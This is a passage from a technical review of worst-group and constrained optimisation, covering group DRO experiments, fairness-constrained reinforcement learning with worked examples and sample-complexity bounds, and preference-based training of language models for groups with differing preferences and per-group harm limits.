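In the Stanford task of predicting death, group DRO's only improvement was to reduce calibration error by 0.0037 for patients aged 75 to 90. Balanced sampling improved calibration for Black patients by about the same amount. Choosing models by their worst group's AUC raised overall AUC by about 0.007 and helped women and patients in the "other" racial category. However, it did not raise the worst group's AUC, and it made overall calibration worse.

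Group DRO did the most harm when groups were based on age, increasing loss and calibration error, particularly for younger patients. About 4.1% of patients aged 75 to 90 died in hospital, compared with 0.7% of those under 30, and logarithmic loss tends to be higher in groups where death is less rare. Group DRO therefore gives more weight to older patients, even if the model already predicts their deaths as well as it can. A version that first subtracted the part of the loss due to each group's death rate did the least harm, which agrees with the earlier evidence for using regret when some groups are harder to predict.

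The test may have been somewhat unfavourable to group DRO. Pfohl and colleagues chose the network size, learning rate and dropout (a form of regularisation) for ordinary training and reused them for group DRO, although Sagawa and colleagues had found that group DRO often needs stronger regularisation. Some groups were also too small for precise estimates. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that worst-group methods might help more with smaller data sets, simpler models or extreme imbalance. When ordinary training is not good enough for a group, they recommend collecting more data on that group or finding inputs that better predict its outcomes.

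### Comparisons from 2026

Recent experiments still show large gains for the worst group when the groups depend on the label. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) tested toxicity classifiers on 16 groups of online comments, each defined by an identity mentioned in the comment and the comment's correct label.

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.1% | 2.2% |
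| Robust training without named groups | 79.8% | 24.7% |
| Group DRO with an allowance for contaminated data | 82.8% | 51.6% |

The last method, which the paper introduces, lost 6.3 points of average accuracy and gained 49.4 points for the worst group, or about 0.13 points lost per point gained. Robust training without named groups lost about 0.41 points per point gained. The new method also had higher average accuracy than plain group DRO and the highest worst-group accuracy of all the methods tested. Since one robust method can beat another on both measures, some of the average accuracy lost in an experiment may be due to a poor training method rather than an unavoidable conflict between groups.

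How much average performance a method gives up also depends on which population the average covers. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) compared the overall accuracy of robust methods and ordinary training on its evaluation data. In two settings with the CelebA photographs, robust methods scored 81% to 91%, against 68% to 70% for ordinary training. In three settings with the bird photographs, their average accuracy ranged from 14.9 points below ordinary training's to 0.1 points above it. Robust methods can raise the average when the evaluation data contain more of the groups that ordinary training neglects. If B were half of the people in the three-model example, model 1's average loss would be 0.225 and model 2's would be 0.15, so tightening a limit from 0.40 to 0.20 would lower average loss for that population.

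Averages may also hide which groups lose accuracy. In one case in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026), group DRO improved accuracy for minority groups but reduced it for majority groups. In another, it classified many more minority cases correctly and kept the majority's accuracy high, although the model became less confident. Group DRO also took much more computation, often needing several hundred passes through the data and sometimes more than a thousand, while ordinary training usually converged well before 300.

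The choice between methods may matter less where developers already use a robust one. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) adapted large pre-trained models to five tabular benchmarks. Worst-group accuracy averaged 71.8% for group DRO and 73.7% for the paper's own method when both had the true group labels. With estimated labels, the paper's method still reached 72.6%.

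Some language-model results show no tradeoff. *STaR-DRO* (2026) fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 and measured its loss on held-out cases from nine groups. Its method gives groups limited extra weight for excess loss and takes their earlier losses into account. The method produced a lower loss than standard fine-tuning on all nine groups. Its average group loss was 34.4% below that of standard group DRO, which also improved on standard fine-tuning.

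Singh and colleagues' theorem predicts that reweighting should matter less as models become more flexible, but it concerns the lowest loss on the training data. The losses here are on held-out cases, so they are compatible with the theorem. A model with a lower loss on every group also has a lower average loss, so standard fine-tuning had not found the best available model for new cases. In such cases, reweighting the groups can improve training itself, as the limits may have done for Hu, Wu and Smith, and this improvement can outweigh the average performance lost by protecting the worst group.

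## How do the two work in reinforcement learning?

Most of the models discussed so far make one prediction per case, and the prediction does not affect which case comes next. In reinforcement learning, a policy acts repeatedly, and each action helps determine the situation it faces next. The policy therefore affects both how often it encounters each group and how well it treats that group.

### The two decision problems

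The usual setting is a Markov decision process. At each step the policy sees the current state, takes an action and receives a reward. The state and the action together determine the probability of each possible next state. An episode lasts H steps. (Some versions have no last step and discount later rewards instead. A discount of 1% per step has roughly the same effect as H = 100.)

Let V(π) be the expected total reward of a policy π over an episode, and C_g(π) the expected total cost that falls on group g. A constrained Markov decision process with per-group bounds is the problem

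maximise V(π), subject to C_g(π) ≤ γ_g for every group g.

The max-min version gives each group its own total reward, V_g(π), and solves

maximise, over policies π, the smallest group reward min_g V_g(π).

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) gives the example of a wireless sensor network with a limit on average power consumption. For the max-min version, *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Max-Min Criterion* (Byeon, Park and colleagues, 2025) suggests setting traffic lights so that drivers on the worst-served road wait as little as possible. Minimising the largest group cost instead can favour a policy that does nothing, because such a policy often has the lowest cost for every group, like the classifier that always predicted "no".

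The max-min problem and the constrained problem can both be written as linear programs. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) uses the fact that a policy's totals depend only on its visit frequencies, meaning how often it is expected to take each action in each state. Each total is the sum of these frequencies times the corresponding rewards, and averaging the frequencies of two policies gives the frequencies of a third. The earlier results on multipliers and mixtures therefore still apply, even though the totals are not concave in the policy's action probabilities. For neural networks, the results hold only approximately, because a network can represent only some policies.

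### Why the best policy may have to be random

With a single reward to maximise, there is always a best policy that takes the same action every time it is in a given state. With limits or a max-min objective, such a policy may not exist. Park and colleagues give an example with one state, three actions and two rewards, which could belong to two different groups.

| Action | Reward to A | Reward to B |
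|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

A policy that always takes the same action can give the worse-off group at most 1 per step, by taking action 3. A policy that picks action 1 or 2 with equal probability at each step gives each group an average of 1.5 per step.

Limits can also make a policy that mixes actions better than any fixed action. Suppose B must receive at least 1.2 per step on average and the aim is to maximise A's reward. The best policy takes action 1 with probability 0.6 and action 2 with probability 0.4, which gives A an average of 1.8 per step. The only fixed action that meets the limit is action 2, which gives A nothing.

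A policy can also balance groups by remembering what each has received. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) describes an agent that has already earned 10 for one objective and nothing for the other, and must now choose between final rewards of (0, 10) and (5, 5). Choosing (0, 10) brings the episode's totals to (10, 10), while (5, 5), which looks fairer on its own, would bring them to (15, 5). Memory matters when the aim is to balance every episode. Park and colleagues note that if only expected totals matter, a policy without memory is enough, as long as it can randomise.

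### Training with thousands of overlapping groups

As noted earlier, Eaton and colleagues maximise total reward while every group receives at least α. In their setting, groups are sets of states. If the states are neighbourhoods and the actions deliver disaster relief, for example, a delivery counts towards every group to which that neighbourhood belongs. Let g(s) be 1 if state s belongs to group g and 0 otherwise. The learner in their version of the learner-regulator game then maximises the combined reward

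r(s, a) + Σ_g λ_g (r(s, a) g(s) − α/H).

The term α/H is the same at every step, so it does not affect the learner's choice. The rest is the ordinary reward multiplied by one plus the sum of the multipliers for the state's groups. An ordinary reinforcement learning method can therefore serve as the learner without any information about groups or limits.

The regulator's multipliers can sum to at most C. In the simplest version, the regulator puts all of C on the group furthest below α, or sets every multiplier to zero if no group is below α.

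Finding the worst-off group is difficult when there are many groups. Twenty yes-or-no attributes give about a million intersectional groups, so checking each one soon becomes too slow. Eaton and colleagues assume an optimisation routine that can search for the group definition with the lowest total reward over the states visited so far. They add random noise to the past totals before each search to keep the regulator from overreacting to small differences. The number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so going from ten attributes to twenty at most doubles that part of the bound.

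For small processes, however, the bound also grows with the sixth power of the number of states. With 10 states, C = 25 and a tolerance of 0.05, the bound is 8 trillion rounds. For processes with too many states to list, Eaton and colleagues prove a similar result if a small set of states is enough to tell any two groups apart. Groups defined by combinations of attributes meet this condition. For other kinds of groups, they offer a simpler algorithm in which the learner and the regulator each respond to the average of the other's past choices. It converges eventually, but possibly very slowly.

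### The graph experiment

Eaton and colleagues tested the simpler algorithm on a small artificial social network in which a few nodes have many connections. The agent starts at a random node, and at each step it either moves along an edge or stays put. The number of edges at a node determines its group and its reward. The reward per step is 0.1 for nodes with one or two edges, 0.2 for those with three and 0.3 for the rest.

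Without limits, the best policy goes to a node in the best-connected group and stays there, earning at most 0.3 per step and giving the other groups almost nothing. Eaton and colleagues then required every group to receive an average of at least 0.04 per step, with C = 25. After a few rounds, the learned mixture of policies met this limit for all three groups and kept meeting it for the rest of the run. When they raised the limit, total reward fell and the groups' rewards moved closer together until they were equal.

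The loss in reward is easy to calculate because a group's average reward is its reward per step times the share of steps spent in that group. The table shows the best result any policy could achieve.

| Edges at node | Reward per step | Share of steps, limit of 0.04 | Group reward, limit of 0.04 | Share of steps, max-min | Group reward, max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0.1 | 40% | 0.04 | 55% | 0.055 |
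| 3 | 0.2 | 20% | 0.04 | 27% | 0.055 |
| 4 or more | 0.3 | 40% | 0.12 | 18% | 0.055 |
| Total | | 100% | 0.20 | 100% | 0.164 |

The limit of 0.04 reduces total reward by a third, from 0.30 to 0.20, and the max-min objective reduces it by 45%. Each increase of 0.01 in the limit reduces total reward by 0.025. The corresponding multipliers are 2 for the first group and 0.5 for the second. With these multipliers, a step in any group is worth 0.3 to the learner. The multipliers total 2.5, so a cap of 25 was ample.

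### Totals depend on the number of visits

The max-min policy in the table spends more than half its time in the group with the lowest reward per step, because a group's reward is a sum over visits. The same definition makes a rarely visited group look badly off even if the policy treats everyone alike. Suppose a clinic sees 90 patients from group A and 10 from group B each day, and every patient gets a benefit of 0.9. The group rewards are 81 and 9. If no patient can gain more than 1, B's total cannot exceed 10, so a rule that each group must total at least 20 cannot be met. The max-min objective would favor a policy that raised B's total slightly, even if A's fell by much more.

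With costs, the mistake is reversed, and the smaller group can look safer than it is. If the clinic harms 10% of its 90 patients from A and 50% of its 10 patients from B, the groups' total costs are 9 and 5, so B looks safer. A policy can also meet a limit on B's total cost by turning B's patients away.

Eaton and colleagues point out that each group can have its own limit, α_g. This solves the first problem when the policy cannot change who arrives. For example, a minimum of 0.8 per patient becomes a minimum total of 72 for the 90 patients in A and 8 for the 10 patients in B.

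If the policy does affect how often it visits each group, one can subtract the required minimum from the reward. Requiring an average reward of at least 0.8 per visit is the same as requiring the expected total of (r − 0.8) over the group's visits to be at least zero. This total is still a sum over steps, so the same training method works. The max-min objective is harder to convert because the highest achievable minimum is unknown, so one has to try different values and see which are feasible. In both cases, a policy that never visits a group meets that group's requirement, so a limit per visit may also need a minimum number of visits.

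In *Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025) avoid the problem by giving each group its own decision process, with separate starting states and transition probabilities. A group's return is then what its members can expect, regardless of the group's size. This suits a recommender system whose users belong to different groups, but not a shared resource that can be in only one place at a time. The paper limits the gaps between groups' returns rather than the returns themselves, so a policy can meet the limits by making better-off groups worse off without helping the others.

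### Mixtures that hide violations

Eaton and colleagues use an algorithm that returns a mixture of policies, which has the same weakness as the randomised models described earlier. Suppose the mixture contains two policies in equal shares, and each group has a cost limit of 10.

| | Cost on A | Cost on B |
|---|---|---|
| Policy X | 2 | 18 |
| Policy Y | 18 | 2 |
| Even mixture | 10 | 10 |

The mixture meets both limits exactly on average, but whichever policy the system draws exceeds one of them by 8. This matters a great deal if the developer draws one policy and deploys it. It matters less if the system draws again for every episode and the same people are affected each time, because the harms then even out.

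The graph experiment has the same structure. For almost any set of multipliers, the learner's best response in a long episode is to walk to the node with the highest combined reward and stay there. Each policy in the mixture therefore gives nearly all its reward to one group, even though the mixture as a whole gives every group its 0.04.

Eaton and colleagues propose counting violations but not slack, by replacing each excess h over a limit with max(0, h). Policy X has an excess of 8 on B, and policy Y's slack of 8 now counts as zero, so the average excess on B is 4 and the mixture fails. This works only if the replacement happens for each policy before averaging. The formula in their appendix applies it to the mixture's average excess, which for X and Y is zero with or without the replacement, and they note there that the same mixtures remain feasible.

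If the replacement is made policy by policy, every policy in the mixture must meet every limit, so mixing can no longer satisfy a set of limits that no single policy can meet. If X and Y were the only policies, no common limit below 18 could be met. Training also becomes harder. The combined reward requires rewards for single steps, but max(0, h) cannot be split that way because the excess depends on a policy's expected total over the whole episode.

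In small processes, one can also average the visit frequencies of all the policies in the mixture and build the single randomized policy that has those frequencies. Its expected reward and costs are the same as the mixture's, so it meets the limits by itself. In the example with three actions, tossing the coin at every step gives both groups about 1.5 per step in any long episode. In other processes, individual episodes may still be uneven because one early random choice determines who benefits.

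### Training a single policy

Large processes have too many states for this calculation. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that practitioners usually train with multipliers and deploy the final policy, but the guarantee for the mixture does not apply to that policy. In their test on a small grid world, the final policy of a standard method alternated between meeting and breaking its limits. They used the augmented Lagrangian, which adds the squared penalty described earlier, and proved that its final policy nearly meets the limits and earns nearly the best possible reward. On simulated robot control tasks, where the proof does not apply, it performed about as well as established methods that needed much more engineering.

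Another approach rewards the policy for being random. In the three-action example, the right group weights are one half each, so actions 1 and 2 both score 1.5, and an ordinary learner may pick either one and leave a group with nothing. Park and colleagues add a bonus proportional to the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices. The bonus makes the best policy unique. With a bonus of size 0.5, that policy takes actions 1 and 2 with probability 0.42 each and gives each group 1.42 per step. With a bonus of 0.1, each group gets 1.498, close to the best possible 1.5.

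*Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of bonus for limits. To bring the final policy within ε of the best reward and within ε of meeting every limit, its method needs a number of policy updates proportional to 1/ε^3.5, so halving the error takes about 11 times as many updates. The bound for the augmented Lagrangian is proportional to 1/ε⁶, so halving the error takes 64 times as many. The proof also avoids the assumption, made in most earlier proofs, that an episode could start in any state, which is rarely true in practice.

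For the max-min objective, Byeon and colleagues add a second entropy bonus that keeps the group weights spread out, and prove that the final policy converges. However, the proof requires this second bonus to be very large. With two groups, three actions, rewards of at most 1, a discount of 10% per step and a policy entropy bonus of 0.1, it must be about 3 million, although no group's total discounted reward can exceed 10. The group weights then stay almost equal, so the policy comes close to maximising the average group reward instead of the smallest. The experiments are better evidence for the method. With neural networks, which the proof does not cover, it clearly outperformed earlier max-min methods on many tasks, including traffic-light control.

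### How much data each needs

Vaswani and colleagues worked out how much data it takes to learn a policy under one limit. The amount depends on whether the policy may slightly exceed that limit. They assumed that the developer has a simulator that can produce a random next state for any state and action, and that each step's reward and cost are between 0 and 1. N is the number of state-action pairs. The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

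| Requirement | Samples |
|---|---|
| Reward within ε of the best, no limit | N H³/ε² |
| Reward within ε of the best, limit exceeded by at most ε | N H³/ε² |
| Reward within ε of the best, limit never exceeded | N H⁵/(ε²ζ²) |

A limit that the policy may slightly exceed adds essentially nothing to the data needed. A strict limit multiplies the data needed by (H/ζ)², where H is the highest possible total cost and ζ is the gap between the limit and the lowest cost any policy can achieve. A gap of 10% of H therefore means 100 times as much data, and a gap of 1% means 10,000 times as much. Vaswani and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better in the strict case.

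The room matters because a strict limit again requires a margin for sampling error. Each unit of margin lowers the reward by the multiplier, which can be as large as about H/ζ. To keep the loss of reward below ε, the margin can be no larger than about εζ/H. Estimating costs that precisely takes (H/ζ)² times as many samples as estimating them to within ε.

The same pattern appears in other settings. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) derives the same two formulas for an agent that has no simulator and must explore by acting, using bounds on the agent's mistakes during learning. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives a bound for long-run average reward that also grows with 1/ζ².

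*Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) extended the analysis to m limits, such as one for each group. Its bound on the number of samples needed is m times as high as for one limit if small violations are allowed, and m³ times as high if they are not. With ten groups, the factors are 10 and 1,000. Nobody has shown that the factor of m³ is unavoidable.

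With several groups, ζ is the largest margin by which a single policy can satisfy every limit at once. For a common limit γ on group costs, ζ = γ − γ*, so the solution to the worst-group problem also determines how much data a strict limit needs. Suppose the three models from the first section were policies, with γ* = 0.18. A limit of 0.30 leaves a margin of 0.12 and a limit of 0.20 leaves 0.02, so the second needs 36 times as much data. At a limit of γ*, the margin is zero and the bound is infinite.

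The max-min objective avoids this problem because it requires only a policy whose smallest group reward is within ε of the best possible. In principle, a developer could find such a policy by searching for the highest minimum reward that a policy can give every group, to within ε, and reusing the same samples for each attempt. This should take about as much data as meeting per-group limits when small violations are allowed. But a developer who also wanted to guarantee every group a fixed level of reward would again need a margin.

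These bounds all apply to the final policy. Song and colleagues also require the limits to hold, with high probability, in every episode of training. Their method needs a policy already known to meet the limits by some margin, which it uses until it has enough data to try others safely. Over a long run, the average reward lost per episode is inversely proportional to the margin and to the square root of the number of episodes. Halving the margin therefore requires four times as many episodes for the same average loss, the same rate of increase as for a strict limit with a simulator.

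## What has been found in training language models for groups with different preferences?

Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning, with rewards based on people's judgements of the models' answers. People disagree about which answers are good, and a reward that averages their judgements favours the largest group. Several teams have used worst-group objectives to correct this. Others have trained language models under limits on harm, but those limits apply to an average over everybody.

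### Learning from comparisons

The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts with a reference model π_ref that already follows instructions. Annotators see a prompt x with two answers and choose the better one. A second network, the reward model, then learns a score r(x, y) for each answer y. Most reward models assume the Bradley–Terry rule, under which an annotator chooses answer y over answer y′ with probability

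1 / (1 + exp(r(x, y′) − r(x, y))).

The gap between two scores is therefore the logarithm of the odds that an annotator chooses one answer over the other. In the last stage, the developer trains a policy π to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The KL term (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy's answers have moved from the reference model's, and β sets the penalty for moving. If the policy could be any distribution over answers, the best one would give each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β).

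Suppose that 80% of annotators, group A, choose short answers over long ones 90% of the time. The other 20%, group B, choose long answers 60% of the time. Overall, the annotators choose the short answer 80% of the time, which is odds of 4 to 1. A single reward model learns those odds. If the reference model gives short and long answers equally often and β = 0.5, the trained policy has odds of 4², or 16 to 1. It therefore gives the short answers the majority prefers 94% of the time, compared with 80% among the annotators.

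### Training for the least satisfied group

In *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), Chakraborty and others gave an impossibility result for aligning a model with diverse preferences through a single reward. The example shows the difficulty. A's choices imply that the short answer should score about 2.2 higher than the long one, and B's imply that it should score 0.4 lower, but the single reward model puts it 1.4 higher for everybody. Their alternative has three steps:

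1. Sort the annotators into groups, from records or with a clustering algorithm.
2. Train a separate reward model r_g on each group's comparisons.
3. Train one policy to maximise the smallest group reward, min_g E[r_g(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

In practice, the third step is to repeatedly find the group with the lowest average reward and train on that group's reward model. *MPO* (2025) relates this to the common method of training on a weighted sum of rewards. The max-min objective uses the weights that make the sum smallest, so it is group DRO with rewards in place of losses.

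Chakraborty and others tested the method on GPT-2, with groups that cared about sentiment or conciseness, and on the larger Tulu2-7B. Both models are now old, but Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, still call the method the de facto framework for fairness between groups with different preferences.

In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024), Ramesh and others did without reward models. They built on direct preference optimization, which uses the fact that if a policy is the best one for some reward, that reward must equal β ln(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry rule gives a loss for each comparison that depends only on the policy. Averaging it over group g's comparisons gives a group loss L_g(π), and training minimises the largest group loss by putting more weight on groups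 with higher losses.

The policy also receives a group label, so it can answer A and B differently. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, object that this objective controls only the largest loss, so a group with a smaller loss may still be far from the best it could have. This can happen in the example, where even the best possible predictions would give a loss of 0.67 on B and 0.33 on A, because B's choices are less consistent. Since B's loss could not fall below 0.67, the objective would not reward reducing A's loss from 0.67 to 0.33. Using regret instead of loss would avoid this.

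### When the least satisfied group is a small minority

Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the GPT-2 experiment with film reviews, where the majority liked positive reviews and the minority liked concise ones. As the minority's share of the annotators fell, MaxMin-RLHF performed worse for the minority relative to a policy trained on the true rewards. The minority came close to parity with the majority only once it made up about 20% of the annotators.

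The max-min objective can give a small group all the weight in training, but that group's reward model is fitted to very few comparisons. If the model mispredicts what the group prefers, giving it more weight does not help the group.

SharedRep-RLHF addresses this problem by letting the groups share part of the reward model. A common layer, trained on comparisons from all the groups, extracts a few features of an answer, and each group has its own weights on those features. The policy is then trained to maximise the smallest group reward, as before.

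The experiments covered film reviews, school mathematics problems and single-turn dialogue. In the first two tasks, the groups were artificial and their preferences followed formulas. For film reviews, the majority's score measured conciseness, while the minority's was 70% positive sentiment and 30% conciseness. For the mathematics problems, answered by a model with 1.5 billion parameters, correctness made up 20% of both groups' scores. The other 80% was brevity for the majority and patient, step-by-step explanation for the minority. The table shows how often the trained policy's answer scored higher under the minority's formula than an answer from a policy trained on the true rewards.

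| Minority share | Film reviews, separate reward models | Film reviews, shared features | Mathematics, separate reward models | Mathematics, shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21.4% | 25.3% | 19.9% | 29.7% |
| 5% | 25.2% | 26.0% | 4.9% | 25.3% |
| 10% | 28.3% | 31.8% | 11.4% | 28.9% |
| 15% | not reported | not reported | 30.5% | 24.9% |
| 20% | 24.0% | 31.5% | 31.7% | 22.8% |

Mukherjee and colleagues report a gain in win rate of up to 20 percentage points, which comes from the mathematics task with a 5% minority. The size of that gain is uncertain because the separate reward models did much worse with a 5% minority than with a 1% minority, which is hard to explain except by large differences between training runs. On the same task, separate reward models were ahead once the minority reached 15%. Like the other kinds of pooling described earlier, sharing features seems to help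 a group with very little data and may hold back a group with enough.

The accompanying theorem is too strong, because it states that the error in each group's reward model shrinks as the whole data set grows, whatever the size of the group. Only a group's own comparisons carry information about its weights on the shared features. If a group supplied no comparisons, a million from other people would not show whether its members preferred brevity or explanation.

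### Which group has the lowest reward?

Training for the worst-off group requires comparing rewards across groups, but people's choices between answers do not make this possible. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, point out that adding the same number to a group's rewards for every answer to a prompt leaves the predicted choices unchanged. The zero point of each reward model is therefore arbitrary.

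The table shows three pairs of reward models for groups A and B. All three pairs make identical predictions about every choice. The last column gives the share of long answers that maximises the smaller of the two groups' rewards, ignoring the KL penalty.

| Zero point | A's reward for short, long | B's reward for short, long | Best share of long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group's less preferred answer scores 0 | 2.2, 0 | 0, 0.4 | 85% |
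| The two answers average 0 | 1.1, −1.1 | −0.2, 0.2 | 50% |
| As in the first row, with 3 added for B | 2.2, 0 | 3, 3.4 | 0% |

The same data can thus justify giving long answers most of the time or never. Mukherjee and colleagues claim that the worst-off group is the one whose own ideal policy spreads its answers most evenly. This can't be right in general. B's ideal policy is more even than A's in every row, because it depends only on the gap between B's two rewards, but in the last row A always has the lower reward.

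One way to fix the zero point is to measure each group's gain over the reference model. Latham and Moharrami mention this as an option for limits. The second row of the example uses this measure. The best policy is then the reference model itself, because any change would help one group and harm the other.

The size of the gaps is also a problem. A's gap of 2.2 is more than five times B's gap of 0.4, but this reflects how consistently each group chooses, not how much its members care. The reward model would be the same whether everyone in B slightly prefers long answers or 60% of them badly want long answers and 40% badly want short ones.

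These problems are smaller when the reward has a fixed scale. In *APPA*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026) trained models to predict how different groups answer opinion surveys. The groups were countries in one data set and demographic groups within a country in the other. Each group's reward ranged from 0 to 1 and measured how closely the model's predictions matched that group's answers, so a score of 0.6 meant roughly the same thing for every group.

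The study compared three ways of combining the group rewards: taking the average, taking the minimum, and a new method that gives more weight to groups with lower recent scores. Under the new method, a group with a recent score of 0.6 gets 73% of the weight and one with 0.7 gets 27%, whereas the minimum would ignore the second group. Across three models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters, the new method improved the worst group's score over averaging by 28% at best. Its average score was also higher than the minimum's in most of the tests. The targets were another model's estimates of the survey answers, and these could be least accurate for the groups with the least data.

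### Limits on average harm

Work on harmful answers has mostly taken the other approach and set a limit. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai and others collected two judgements on each pair of answers, one about which was more helpful and one about which was more harmful. They trained a reward model r on the first and a cost model c on the second. The policy then solves

maximise E[r(x, y)] subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ γ,

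usually with the KL penalty as well. Training enforces the limit with a multiplier λ. As Chittepu and colleagues noted when they built their high-confidence method, Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee about how likely the trained model is to meet the limit.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) shows how to apply the limit without retraining. For any λ, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) exp((r(x, y) − λ c(x, y))/β), and its average cost never rises as λ rises. The method can therefore find the right λ by repeatedly halving an interval, using a small set of prompts and sampled answers. It then samples several answers to each new prompt and returns the one with the highest r − λc. The method improved the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, and performed nearly as well as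 methods that retrain the model.

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) extends the approach to several limits at once, giving each criterion its own threshold and multiplier. The method predicts the next change in the policy and the multipliers and corrects each step accordingly, to keep the last policy from swinging back and forth across its limits. The last policy provably approaches the solution if it can be any distribution over answers, but for a real network it gets only to within some distance of the solution.

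Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, found a problem with adding several limits to a popular training method. The method samples a group of answers to one prompt (the "group" in its name refers to these answers, not to people) and divides each answer's score by the standard deviation within the group. If the score already combines the reward with all the costs, raising the multiplier on one cost changes the standard deviation, which changes the influence of the reward and every other limit. Standardising the reward and each cost separately before combining them avoids this. With this change, limits set as target rates of violation held better in a grid world, a driving benchmark and a mathematical reasoning task.

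*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) goes further by requiring every policy tried during training to meet the limits on harms such as toxicity, deception and privacy violations.

A limit also needs a zero point, and comparisons can make it unreliable too. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) explains that the cost model in Safe RLHF learns from both safe/unsafe labels and comparisons between answers. Because k answers to a prompt have k labels but k(k − 1)/2 comparisons, the comparisons can outweigh the labels. When two safe answers are compared, training pushes up the cost of the slightly less safe one, possibly into the unsafe range. In one example, someone writing a novel asked how a character could pick a lock, and the answer was to call a locksmith or wait. Safe RLHF's cost model rated this harmless answer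 unsafe, with a score of 0.80, while the paper's own cost model, trained only on labels, gave it 0.05.

### A separate harm limit for each group

Each of these limits applies to an average over all prompts. Suppose that 90% of prompts come from group A and 10% from group B, and that the policy gives harmful answers to 1% of A's prompts and 20% of B's. The average is 2.9%, which satisfies a limit of 3%. A policy could also satisfy separate limits for toxicity, deception and privacy with the same gap between the groups on all three.

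The version with a limit for each group is

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to E[c(x, y) | g] ≤ γ_g for every group g,

where the expectation for group g covers only prompts from its members. It needs little new machinery. If the policy sees the prompt but not the user's group, adding the multipliers gives each answer the score

r(x, y) − c(x, y) Σ_g λ_g P(g | x)/p_g.

Here p_g is the group's share of all prompts and P(g | x) is the probability that prompt x came from one of its members. In the example, a prompt that everybody is equally likely to send has P(B | x) = 0.1, so B's limit adds λ_B to the penalty per unit of harm. If a prompt comes from B nine times in ten, the limit adds 9λ_B. The policy therefore becomes most cautious on prompts that come mostly from B's members.

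This works only if the two groups send different prompts. If they ask the same questions and the answers offend or mislead group B but not group A, the developer needs a separate cost model c_g for each group, trained on that group's judgements.

None of these studies trains a language model under a separate harm limit for each group of people. Latham and Moharrami's formulation comes closest. It maximises the general population's reward while keeping a protected group's average reward above a minimum, and they extend it to several groups. A cautious version of their algorithm for one group raises the minimum by the largest likely error in that group's reward model, then either returns a policy that meets the original minimum with high probability or reports that it cannot certify one. Errors in the protected group's reward model affect the result more than errors in the general population's.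 With N comparisons, the effect of the protected group's errors shrinks in proportion to 1/√N instead of 1/N, and it grows with the multiplier.

Their experiment used about 74,000 pairs of answers labelled for safety and helpfulness, rather than the preferences of different groups of people. It maximised safety subject to a minimum average helpfulness score of −0.647. The reference policy scored −0.887. The new policy scored −0.648 on the training data and −0.629 on about 7,000 test pairs, while the average safety score rose from −1.90 to −1.60. However, the policy only chose between the two answers already recorded for each prompt, so no language model learned to write different answers. The minimum was also set relative to the learned scores, at 70% of the way from the reference policy's score to the score of the most helpful choices. For a real group, someone would have to justify the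 minimum and set the zero point of the group's reward.

In *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) train reward models with a tolerance for each group, but the tolerance applies to gaps between groups. One of their constraints limits how far each group may differ from a reference group in the average probability that the reward model gives to the answer people preferred. They report less bias and fewer harmful answers across several language models, with no loss of quality. A reward model could meet such a constraint by lowering the probability for better-served groups instead of raising it for the others, which a minimum probability for each group would prevent.

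### Comparing each group with its own best

Brodkey and colleagues compare each group's result with the best that group could have had, so they don't need to identify the worst-off group. For a given prompt, each group's benchmark is the fixed distribution over possible answers that is best for that group, chosen from those close enough to a reference distribution. Their policy has to do nearly as well for each group as that group's benchmark, and it may use a different distribution for each combination of groups a user belongs to.

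The learning algorithm, GLHF, keeps one distribution and one weight for each group. A user who belongs to several groups gets a weighted mixture of those groups' distributions. After the user compares one pair of answers, the algorithm updates the distributions and weights of all the user's groups. This avoids learning separately about every combination of groups, which would leave very little data for each combination.

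The first guarantee, about choices, is that for every group at once, no fixed distribution beats the policy by more than a small margin in head-to-head comparisons averaged over the group's members. The margin is the probability of winning minus the probability of losing. This guarantee requires no assumption about how satisfaction relates to choices, so the zero point of the rewards does not matter.

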